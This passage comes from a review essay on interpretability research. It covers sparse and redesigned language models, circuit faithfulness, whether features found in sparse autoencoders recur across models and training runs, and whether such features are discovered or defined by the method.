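| 90% of weights removed | 15.8% | 24.9% |

The circuits of the pruned models contain roughly three and nine times fewer weights than those of the dense model, but only because the pruned models have fewer weights overall. The circuits have slightly more nodes than the dense model's, and only about a third of the classes have smaller circuits. The remaining weights do fall into more distinct groups, which one might have taken as a sign of simpler computation.

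These results confirm that the number of edges in a circuit can fall greatly without the computation getting simpler. They don't show that this happened in weight-sparse language models, where Drori found that circuits also had fewer nodes on most of his tasks.

Zhang also compared the pruned models with a dense model given the same extra training. The extra training alone changed most measures of individual neurons at least as much as removing 70% of the weights did. For example, a score for how well neurons distinguish classes fell from 0.853 to 0.773 in the dense model with extra training, and to 0.791 in a pruned one. Someone who compared the pruned model only with the original would have attributed this drop to the missing weights, though the extra training could account for it.

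The same study provides some of the better evidence that circuits can be faithful. Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights without further training, then restored only those in the circuit for one class, about 4% of the weights in the model's main layers. This undid 93% of the damage to that class on average, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators, the class with the greatest damage, fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when its circuit was restored. The circuits therefore contained weights that the class depended on, and the search for them had not used this test. However, they came from a dense model and were extracted with more safeguards than in the earlier language-model work. Nobody has reported the same test on weight-sparse transformers.

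A dense model has already organised its computation before pruning, and the pruning methods Zhang used don't favour weights that would keep the classes separate. Gao and colleagues' models had to learn with fewer and fewer weights as training went on, so they could reorganise themselves to suit the limit. Zhang proposes that this difference explains the different results, and suggests testing the idea by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. A compromise between the two approaches may also be possible. According to Zhang, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) obtained smaller circuits from finished language models by rewriting their weights as products of sparse matrices. This creates new units between the old ones, whereas pruning keeps the dense model's units.

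## Whether ordinary models share the engineered features, 2025 to 2026

Even a faithful circuit in a weight-sparse model describes only that model. To show that an ordinary dense model has the same features, researchers have to find the matching directions in it and test what those directions do. Gao and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, training a sparse model together with a way to translate between its activations and a dense model's.

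### Bridges between a dense and a sparse model

A bridge connects the two models' residual streams just before each attention part and each MLP part. Its encoder predicts the sparse model's residual vector from the dense model's, and its decoder does the reverse. The decoder is a linear map, and the encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. As Gao and colleagues point out, this makes each bridge a kind of sparse autoencoder. Unlike in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the hidden layer has to match the residual stream of a working language model, which computes each channel from its own earlier layers and uses the result to predict text.

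The dense model is already finished at this point. Training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges together, and adds three terms to the usual next-token loss:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between a translated vector and the vector that the other model really has at that point, relative to that vector's size.
- For the dense-to-sparse loss, the dense model processes the text up to some point, the encoder translates its residual vector, and the sparse model does the rest.
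- For the sparse-to-dense loss, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

Both mixed losses compare the final predictions with the dense model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. They are useful because a translation with a small squared error could still lose a small part of the vector that later layers depend on.

A model with four layers has eight attention and MLP parts, so taking each part from one network or the other gives 2^8 = 256 possible mixed models. Training on all of them would take a lot of compute, so the mixed losses cover only combinations that switch between the networks once.

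To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues found the circuit for a task in the sparse model and chose a node that mattered for the task and seemed to have a clear meaning. They then converted a change in this node into a change in the dense model's activations:

change = strength × (wanted activation − actual activation) × decoder weights.

The strength runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a channel is 2 for double quotation marks and −2 for single ones, and its decoder weights begin (0.1, −0.3). Turning double into single at full strength then adds a vector that begins −4 × (0.1, −0.3) = (−0.4, 1.2). (The real procedure also corrects for a difference in scale between the two models.)

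In one experiment, the dense model had to close text that opened with a double quotation mark. The sparse model's circuit resembled the quotation circuit described earlier, including a channel for the type of mark. The researchers moved this channel towards its value for a single mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark.

The other experiment used Python code, where `while True` is followed by a colon but `return True` is followed by a new line. A second sparse model, bridged to the same dense model, had a channel that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The researchers took code ending in `return True` and moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than for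 quotation marks. They describe this as consistent with a partial edit. The dense model might also keep the same information in other directions, or the bridge might have translated the edit badly, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

These interventions on a dense model show that it has a direction that affects which quotation mark it writes. But joint training accounts for part of the match between the two models. The losses push the sparse model to carry whatever information the dense model needs, in a form that a linear map can translate. If the sparse model stores the type of quotation mark in one channel, the decoder weights for that channel more or less have to point in the dense model's direction for quotation mark type. The success is still some evidence that the dense model shares the feature, because training didn't require the information to sit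 in a single readable channel and never involved changing one channel by itself.

It is weaker evidence about sparse models trained on their own. A better test would be to train the two models separately and then fit only the bridges, as Brown and colleagues did when they stitched SoLU and GeLU models together. The two experiments also don't show that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark in the same way as the sparse model. The sparse circuit has one channel for "any quotation mark" and another for "which kind", and the dense model could store the second without ever using the first.

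### Mistakes that both kinds of model make

Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar ability also fail to close long nested lists correctly, the mistake they had predicted from the bracket circuit. Joint training can't explain the shared mistake, since the model with the bracket circuit had no bridges. The researchers conclude that the failure is not peculiar to weight-sparse models.

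That conclusion is fair, but the shared failure is weaker evidence that the models share a mechanism. A dense model could do badly on long lists for other reasons, such as having seen few lists of that length in training. The misleading comment would be a better test, because an unmatched bracket in a comment should fool a model that averages brackets, even when the list is short. One could also look in the dense model for a direction that measures nesting depth and check whether its activation falls as the list grows.

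Gao and colleagues also compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens. The tokens with high loss were mostly the same for both, and the correlation was about as strong as between dense models trained from different random starting points. This is evidence only that the models behave similarly, because any competent model will predict the colon at the end of a `while` line more accurately than the name of a new variable, whatever its internal features are.

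The researchers hope to find shared circuit patterns rather than identical features. They think transformers of all sizes plausibly learn some of the same patterns, in which case a small sparse model could show people what to look for in a large dense one. The long lists fit this idea quite well, since many networks might learn to estimate a count by averaging, even if they store the count in different places.

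### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

Most redesigns assume that the neurons of ordinary models are poor units for explaining behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model. They asked how many neurons it takes to account for a simple behaviour, and whether SAE features do any better.

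The behaviour was making verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, the researchers estimated every unit's effect on this preference from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the units with the largest effects, and fixed the rest at their average activations. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs and measured its faithfulness:

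faithfulness = (P(circuit) − P(nothing)) / (P(model) − P(nothing)).

P is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, and "nothing" means the model with every unit fixed at its average. If P is 4 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit and 0 for "nothing", the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. A second test removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should reduce the same ratio to about zero.

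Two changes of method made neurons look much better than they had in earlier work. One was the choice of what to build circuits from. Previous comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, the vector Bh that it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations, h, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because h, unlike Bh, has a privileged basis. A single neuron generally writes to all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, so a circuit made of output coordinates may need many of them to capture what one neuron does.

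Their other change was a better way of estimating each unit's effect. The basic estimate multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two sentences of a pair by the gradient, which is how fast the preference changes with that activation. Integrated Gradients, the usual method, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations (ten in this study). The newer method, RelP, calculates the gradient once, in a version of the model with its nonlinear steps frozen. For example, it treats attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants. RelP also avoids counting some effects twice. A neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that both depend on the residual vector. If they are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but crediting each number with the whole product gives a total of 12, so RelP halves the gradient. These simplifications affect only the choice of units, since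 the final tests use the real model.

With Integrated Gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. The model has around 459,000 MLP neurons. Neurons also did about as well as SAE features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

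The circuits were much less sparse in their connections. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the largest effects, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. The quotation circuit in the weight-sparse model had nine edges. The tasks and the definitions of an edge are too different for a direct comparison, but a circuit with few neurons can evidently still have too many connections for anyone to read its diagram.

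The researchers also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons, and they picked 23 whose automatically generated labels were particularly meaningful. These labels fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in a different model, using features from a separately trained network. When Arora and colleagues strengthened or reversed each group, five of the six changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made it name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

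People can find small sets of neurons with a predictable effect in an ordinary model, which weakens the case for redesign. But a small circuit doesn't require each neuron to have one meaning. The neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars could belong to a small circuit for cats and another for cars, and a test that used only pictures of cats would not show that it also responds to cars. One neuron in the agreement circuit is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Arora and colleagues describe each neuron's positive and negative activations separately for this reason. They also left out 12 neurons that were active in every circuit they traced, and say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

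The study compares neurons with SAE features, not with the units of a redesigned model, so it can't show that ordinary and redesigned models share features. But the match with Lindsey and colleagues' groups suggests that different models go through similar intermediate steps when they answer this question.

Ordinary architectures have also changed since SoLU. Arora and colleagues suggest that the multiplication inside newer MLP layers may let a model store more features while keeping its activations sparse, and mixture-of-experts models are sparse by design. If that suggestion is right, changes made to improve performance have brought ordinary models somewhat closer to the redesigned ones.

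### Removing attention connections from a finished model

Another approach is to train an ordinary model a little further under a constraint. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention, which normally gives at least a small weight to every earlier token. They put a gate on each connection between two tokens. The gate opens with probability sigmoid(q · k), where q is the query at one token and k is the key at the other. The probability is 95% if q · k is 3 and 5% if it is −3. A closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero, so no information can leak through a very small weight.

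Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss below a target. An adjustable multiplier enforces this limit by shifting weight towards the penalty on open gates when the loss is below the target, and towards prediction when the loss is above it. A further term keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's.

GPT-2 (124 million parameters) kept 0.22% of its attention connections, or fewer than ten per head in a 64-token text, and OLMo (7 billion parameters) kept 0.44%. Draye and colleagues say performance is preserved, though the targets allowed the loss to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo.

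The researchers tested whether the sparse versions were simpler by counting the attention heads that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to repeat a sequence of letters, the number fell from 61 in the original model to 9 in the sparse version. Across the other tasks, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The reduction in heads is more informative, since counting edges favours any model with fewer connections.

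They also trained a transcoder on each version of GPT-2. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a sum of a few features, but it learns to reproduce the output of MLP layers instead of copying activations. In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" led to the answer "small" in the sparse version. Five attention heads accounted for 80% of this connection, compared with more than 40 in the original. Having fewer heads to trace makes it easier to see how one feature affects another. But the two transcoders learned their features separately, so the comparison doesn't establish that both versions have the same features.

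Draye and colleagues think their results suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant. If so, the nine copying heads were already doing the essential work before the extra training. But nine heads don't explain 90% of the original model's preference, and the researchers say the model reorganised its connections during the extra training, so the nine heads may have taken over work that 61 used to share. Checking what those nine did before the extra training would help decide between the two accounts.

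A toy experiment in the same paper shows that two models can produce the same outputs through very different computations. Two small transformers learned to add two-digit numbers correctly. In the one with a penalty on attention connections, each digit of the answer came from the two digits above it, plus any carry. The other spread information about every digit over all the positions. The results for GPT-2 and OLMo are therefore evidence that the ordinary and engineered versions of each model behave similarly. Their shared starting point makes some shared features likely but doesn't identify any.

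### Rewriting the weights of a finished model

The method in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026) changes the original model less. It replaces a weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB, and treats the intermediate values as new units. Each unit adds up a few of the matrix's inputs and passes the result to a few of its outputs. There is no nonlinear function between A and B, so the layer still does roughly what it did before.

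With a limited number of nonzero weights, the product can't match W exactly. The method therefore fits the product to W's output on activations from real text, where errors matter most. It can also fit the weights alone, which gives a closer match to W but a worse language model when most weights are zero.

The researchers first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2. A few thousand tokens were enough for a good replacement, while the methods that train a separate network needed about a million. At equal accuracy, the circuits had fewer edges on all four tasks. The same held for one matrix in each of several larger models, up to Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters.

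As a check, they also factorised the GPT-2 matrix exactly with dense factors. Those circuits needed more edges, so sparsity makes a difference beyond factorisation itself. Part of that difference, though, comes from how edges are counted. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a densely connected unit has 3,840 edges. One experiment had about 767 sparse units per matrix. If the factors together have half as many nonzero weights as the original matrix, each unit has around 1,500 edges on average. A sparse circuit with the same number of units would then have less than half as many edges, though 1,500 connections per unit are still far more than anyone can follow by hand.

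Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 was harder, because the errors built up from layer to layer. The loss was 3.90, and retraining the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights but 140 times as much text. The two models' circuits were broadly similar in size on two tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit hardly affected the model trained from the start. But that model kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on its activations, whereas Gao and colleagues' sparsest models kept one weight in a thousand. The retraining also rewarded good predictions rather than agreement with the original GPT-2, so it is less clear that the full replacement describes the original.

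One experiment tested a unit on the original weights by using the inputs it reads to edit the dense matrix. The edit was meant to raise the score of "down" relative to "left" after "The opposite of up is". The largest edit raised the difference between the two scores by 0.216 and barely affected seven unrelated prompts. The combination of inputs that the unit reads therefore has a use in the ordinary model. The experiment doesn't test what the unit writes, because the researchers chose the direction of the change based on the two answers.

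This is closer to shared features than the attention results are, since the units in a single replaced matrix come directly from an ordinary model's weights. But the same matrix can have several sets of such units. For example, a matrix W that turns inputs a and b into a + b and a − b can be written as W = IW or as W = WI, where I is the matrix that leaves its inputs unchanged. Both versions have six nonzero weights and compute the same thing, but the units are a and b in the first version and a + b and a − b in the second.

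The researchers acknowledge that the units can depend on the text used, the starting point and the number of weights allowed, and they don't assume that each unit has one meaning. The axes of the residual stream are also arbitrary, and changing them can turn a sparse unit into a dense one. A successful decomposition shows that an ordinary model's computation has a sparse description, which may be one of many.

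## Discovery or definition: what the evidence can decide

Each design settles in advance what kind of thing a feature can be. The table shows this for the designs described so far and for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A layer just before the output expresses the model's internal state as a sum of labelled concepts from a list of more than 33,000, plus a remainder for whatever the list doesn't cover. Because the layer only adds, anyone can calculate how much each concept raised or lowered a token's score. A separately trained annotator labelled the training text with these concepts, and the model learned to predict the labels as well as the text.

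| Design | Unit | Test for a feature | What can't be a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Neuron | One short description fits its strongest activations | A pattern spread over several neurons |
| Sparse autoencoder (for comparison) | Direction in a learned dictionary | One description fits the texts that activate it, and removing it changes the output accordingly | Anything without an entry in the dictionary |
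| Codebook layer | Code | One description fits all its firings, and switching it on changes the output accordingly | A property's strength, unless each level has its own code |
| Monet | Expert | The router sends it related tokens, and deleting a group of such experts mainly harms one subject | A distinction that the router doesn't make |
| sgatlin | Pattern of gating weights | Similar patterns occur in similar contexts, and swapping patterns changes the output | A difference between tokens with the same pattern |
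| Weight-sparse transformer | Node with few connections | It belongs to a small circuit that can do a task and that the task depends on | A property that takes many connections to compute |
| Labelled concept layer | Concept from a list | Its activation matches the labels, and strengthening it changes the output accordingly | A property missing from the list |

Some of these exclusions limit the network itself, while others limit only the description of it. A codebook layer can't pass on how strong an activation was, so if later layers use that information, it has to reach them some other way. A SoLU layer still passes on patterns spread over several neurons, but the researchers don't list them as features. The same is true of the information in Steerling-8B's remainder.

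### How a constraint can choose the features

Suppose every input is an object with a colour, a size and a shape, and each of these attributes has ten possible values, giving 1,000 different objects. Each of the 30 values has its own vector of length 1, and all the vectors are at right angles to one another. A layer receives the sum of the three vectors for an object's values and must rebuild this sum from codes.

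A layer allowed to use only one code at a time needs 1,000 codes, one for each object. A layer allowed to use three at a time needs only 30, one for each value. Both rebuild every input exactly, so later layers receive the same numbers from either. But "large red square" has its own code only in the first layer, and "red" only in the second.

With two codes at a time, 110 codes are enough: 100 for pairs of values from two of the attributes, and ten for the values of the third. The pairs could combine colour with size, colour with shape, or size with shape. These three lists of codes are equally short and accurate, so the constraint narrows the choice of features but doesn't settle it. The random starting point of training could decide which list the layer learns.

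Other constraints favour different lists. The next table uses the sparse autoencoder penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths. A single dictionary direction of length 1 needs a strength of √3, or 1.73, to replace three perpendicular vectors. The last column assumes that one neuron detects each code and reads from 30 channels, one for each value.

| Codes at a time | Codes needed | Sparsity penalty | Reading connections |
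|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.73λ | 3,000 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.41λ | 210 |
| 3 | 30 | 3λ | 30 |

An SAE with a large enough dictionary would therefore tend to learn codes for the 1,000 objects, and a network with few connections would tend to learn codes for the 30 values. The better choice may also depend on what later layers compute. A neuron that should respond to anything red needs one connection if there is a code for "red", but 100 if there are only codes for whole objects. For a neuron that should respond to a single kind of object, codes for whole objects are simpler.

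The choice of features made no difference to the familiar inputs, but it does affect how the two layers handle new combinations of attributes. If large red squares never occur in the training data, the layer with 30 codes still rebuilds them correctly from "large", "red" and "square". The other layer has no code for them and has to use the closest one, which will be wrong about one attribute.

### Structure that models share

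On one view, a good design reveals features that exist whether or not anyone builds a network to display them. Gao and colleagues lean toward this view when they describe dense models as approximations of a larger sparse network. The toy-models definition, under which a property is a feature if a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, rests on a similar assumption.

The best argument for this view is that similar units appear in different models. Curve detectors appear in several vision models, and Bricken and colleagues found that SAE features from two separately trained transformers matched each other better than the transformers' neurons did. If units were by-products of a particular design or training run, it would be surprising to find them in other models.

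However, how often the same features reappear depends on how closely one looks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the activations of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had about 33,000 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. The researchers then paired every feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize their average similarity.

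They did this twice, once using the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, and once using the features' directions in the dictionary. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. With nine SAEs instead of two, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the others. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them.

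Many of the unshared features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. An SAE that lacks the first feature isn't obviously faulty, but someone who relied on that SAE would never learn that the feature was available.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference partly to the type of SAE. Across seeds, ReLU SAEs like the one described above shared more features than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. The overlap was also lower for larger dictionaries and higher with longer training.

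Larger SAEs agreed less than smaller ones, which is awkward for the toy-models definition. That definition is about what a larger network would do, and an SAE is roughly that network. If large networks reliably give the same properties their own units, larger SAEs should agree more. But larger dictionaries may need more training, so the trend isn't decisive.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked what changes when the dictionary grows. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller ones). Their main experiments used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features.

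To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. If the smaller SAE reconstructed the model's activations more accurately with the new feature, that feature carried information the smaller SAE had lacked. If reconstruction got worse, the feature mostly repeated what was already there. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were below this threshold when compared with the smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smallest SAE was incomplete and not just less detailed.

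To test for atomic features, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the dictionary directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, and the dictionary it was trained on had 49,152. On average, the meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from four of its entries. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

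To check these breakdowns, they gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. It appears that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of features from smaller ones, as in the attribute example. (Leask and colleagues give a version of it with three colours and three shapes, for which a small SAE learns six features and a large one nine.)

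But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. A meta-SAE also has its own dictionary size and its own limit on how many entries can be active, so there is no more reason to consider its entries atomic than the original SAE's features. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist.

These results make it harder to believe that a complete list of features exists to be discovered. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) had already separated two claims that people often conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent some or many of the features they use as single elements, such as directions, and the strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Finding another thousand clean directions supports the weak claim but is little evidence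 for the strong one.

The difference matters in practice because some researchers have proposed checking whether each of a model's features is safe, and Smith points out that this may be a bad strategy if the strong claim is false. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title, and called an argument from infinite recursion probably fatal to versions of the claim that also require each element to have one meaning. Such a regress could arise if a model needs a separate unit for every concept it represents, since it would then need units for "red", "square", "red square", "a red square beside a blue circle", and so on without end.

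Someone who believes in shared structure can reply that it should be sought in groups of features rather than in individual ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each SAE feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features were responsible for most of the SAE's accuracy in reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. They didn't reappear individually, but groups of them covered much the same region of activation space each time, so the runs seem to differ in which axes they use within that region.

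This is a good reply to the charge that SAE features are arbitrary. But it replaces a claim about features with one about subspaces, and a subspace with no preferred axes doesn't have a list of features. It also leaves open whether anything inside the subspace has a single meaning.

### A different model with its own features

Researchers can also give up the claim about other models, as Tamkin and colleagues did when they said that their method interprets a new network. The argument for this is that the units in a redesigned model take part in its computation, unlike SAE features, so there is no further question of whether the model uses them.

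This fits a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues in the SoLU paper that many models might perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. If so, a developer can pick a readable one, and it doesn't matter that its features differ from those of the others. Madsen and colleagues object to explaining finished models at all, because ordinary training never ties the explanation to the computation. For example, a probe may show that the activations contain some information even though the model doesn't use it.

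One objection to specially built models is that findings about them don't explain the ordinary models people mostly use. Madsen and colleagues propose that people use the special model instead. They report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of comparable open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. In their experiments with smaller models, the penalty from the concept layer didn't grow as computation increased a thousandfold. These are the developers' own results, and 8 billion parameters is still small. Weight-sparse transformers require too much computation to be a realistic replacement for ordinary models.

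A unit can also be a real part of a model and still have the wrong name. In Drori's replication, some nodes were real parts of the model but changed their meaning when the rest of the network was missing. A labelled concept layer begins with the names, but the model might also send the same information through the remainder. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through the concepts, and report that the share rises with scale.

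The position is safest when limited to the claim that a redesigned model's units are its own, which is not in doubt. Researchers still need to test what those units mean, using the same tests they would use on an ordinary model.

### Features relative to a method's assumptions

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every type of SAE assumes a particular arrangement of concepts in the activations and misses concepts arranged differently. They derive each type's assumption from the set of inputs that can activate a unit. For a ReLU unit, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the unit can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else.

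If the activation along a single direction is 0 when nothing relevant is present, 1 for concept A and 3 for concept B, no ReLU unit can respond to A alone. A ReLU unit responds to everything above or below some threshold, so one that is active at 1 must also be active at either 0 or 3. TopK SAEs have more flexible boundaries, but they separate concepts by angle and use the same number of units for each concept.

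Hindupur and colleagues built another SAE, SpaDE, to avoid both limits. Each unit has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the units compete according to how close their prototypes are to the input. In the example, with prototypes at 0, 1 and 3, the unit at 1 responds only to A.

They first tested the SAEs on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored each unit by F1, which is 1 if the unit is active on all of a concept's points and no others. The best ReLU units scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above about 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. SpaDE's best units scored 1 on both.

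Another test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A TopK SAE reproduced a cluster accurately only if it could use more units at once than the cluster had dimensions, so a setting that suited the simplest cluster did not work for the most complex. The other SAEs used more units for the more complex clusters. On activations from a real vision model, SpaDE's best units also matched the ten image classes more closely than the other SAEs' best units did, and scored perfectly on a few classes, such as French horns.

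The meaning of "finding a concept" can depend on the method. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up two dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of capturing such a shape. A method that treats concepts as directions finds a fixed group of directions whose combinations cover the circle, so it represents Tuesday as a mixture of features. A method that treats concepts as points places landmarks around the circle, perhaps one for each day, in which case Tuesday is a feature of its own.

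What researchers count can also change how interpretable a network appears. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the zero weights in a weight-sparse model are trivial to interpret. If those weights are counted, a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 is 99.9% interpretable even if nobody has explained any of its connections.

Even if features are relative to assumptions, some assumptions can be better than others. The ReLU SAEs in the first test missed a cluster that existed whether or not SpaDE was used to find it. Hindupur and colleagues would agree, since they want researchers to match an SAE to the structure of the activations. Their results are evidence against one method suiting every network, which is compatible with structure existing independently of any method.

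A relativist can answer that the experimenters made those clusters themselves. In a trained network, no one can look up the correct grouping. For the vision model, the experimenters judged success by image classes that people had chosen, and the network might divide images differently. They acknowledge that a full account of how models arrange concepts is still missing. SpaDE also depends on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and it may split one concept into several special cases if it uses too few units at once. So in practice researchers can reject an assumption that fits badly, but several may fit about equally well.

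### Usefulness as the only test

A simpler policy is to stop asking which features are real and keep whichever ones help predict and control the model. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as a pragmatically useful decomposition, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

The strongest case for this policy comes from a network small enough to examine completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

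They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted its activations and those of the neurons before it. They found 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. There can be more than one because the same neuron can fit different gates. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only activations above 1.5 do.

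Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. So the large number of explanations isn't due only to an imprecise circuit method.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

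Some of this ambiguity comes from the rules of the exercise. The neuron that adds its inputs can be read as either AND or OR only because an interpretation has to divide its activations into two values. If three were allowed, it could be called a counter. Running each circuit alone also shows only that it is sufficient, so some of the 85 circuits might fail the reverse test that Gao and colleagues used, in which removing the circuit must destroy performance. But stricter rules would have to eliminate tens of thousands of interpretations to leave one, and choosing the smallest circuit wasn't enough.

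If several explanations predict the network's behavior equally well, someone who only wants to predict it can use any of them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that start from different quantities but make identical predictions. They present this pragmatic view as one option, alongside stricter criteria and combinations of several tests.

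Explanations may match on the tests and diverge later, as Drori's pronoun circuits did on prompts with two names of the same gender. A related dispute arose over a method that searches for directions to intervene on. Its critics argued that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the explanation can succeed while misdescribing how the model works. Its defenders replied that the method still let researchers predict and control the model, which was its purpose.

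A pragmatist can fairly treat both problems as failed predictions and ask for wider tests, which makes the policy more demanding than it first appears. But wider tests cover only the situations that somebody has thought of. Anyone who wants to check every feature for safety needs some assurance that the list of features is complete, and success on chosen tasks, however extensive, does not provide it.

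### From separate SAEs to built-in units

Most of the evidence on instability concerns SAEs, and it applies differently to units that are part of the model. Training a second SAE produces another list of features for the same network, whereas training a second codebook model produces a new network, whose codes can differ from the first's without either list being wrong. The results on random seeds therefore don't undermine claims about a single redesigned model, but they do give reason to doubt that another model of the same design would have the same features.

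An incorrect assumption about how concepts are arranged also has different effects in an SAE than in an architecture. An SAE that makes the wrong assumption misses some concepts, but the language model is unchanged. If the assumption is part of the architecture, training can rearrange the concepts to suit it. For example, a codebook layer that compares angles can't distinguish concept A at strength 1 from concept B at strength 3 in the same direction, but earlier layers can learn to represent them in different directions. This is probably part of why Tamkin and colleagues got much better results when they fine-tuned the whole network than when they trained only the codebooks. Because training can adapt a network to a built-in constraint, the constraint's success is poor evidence that ordinary models were already arranged that way.

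The tendency to form combinations carries over more directly. In the codebook model of the finite state machine, only one code could be active at a time, so some codes had to represent a combination, as in the attribute example. These codes stood for a state together with the first digit of the next state. The limit on active codes therefore partly determines what appears in a list of such codes.

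The XOR results apply directly, because they concern circuits and neurons in an ordinary network. A weight-sparse model of the same size has fewer connections and so fewer possible circuits, which should reduce the ambiguity. Some ambiguity evidently remains, since Drori's 77 circuits for one task in one model followed different rules.

### Observations that would separate the positions

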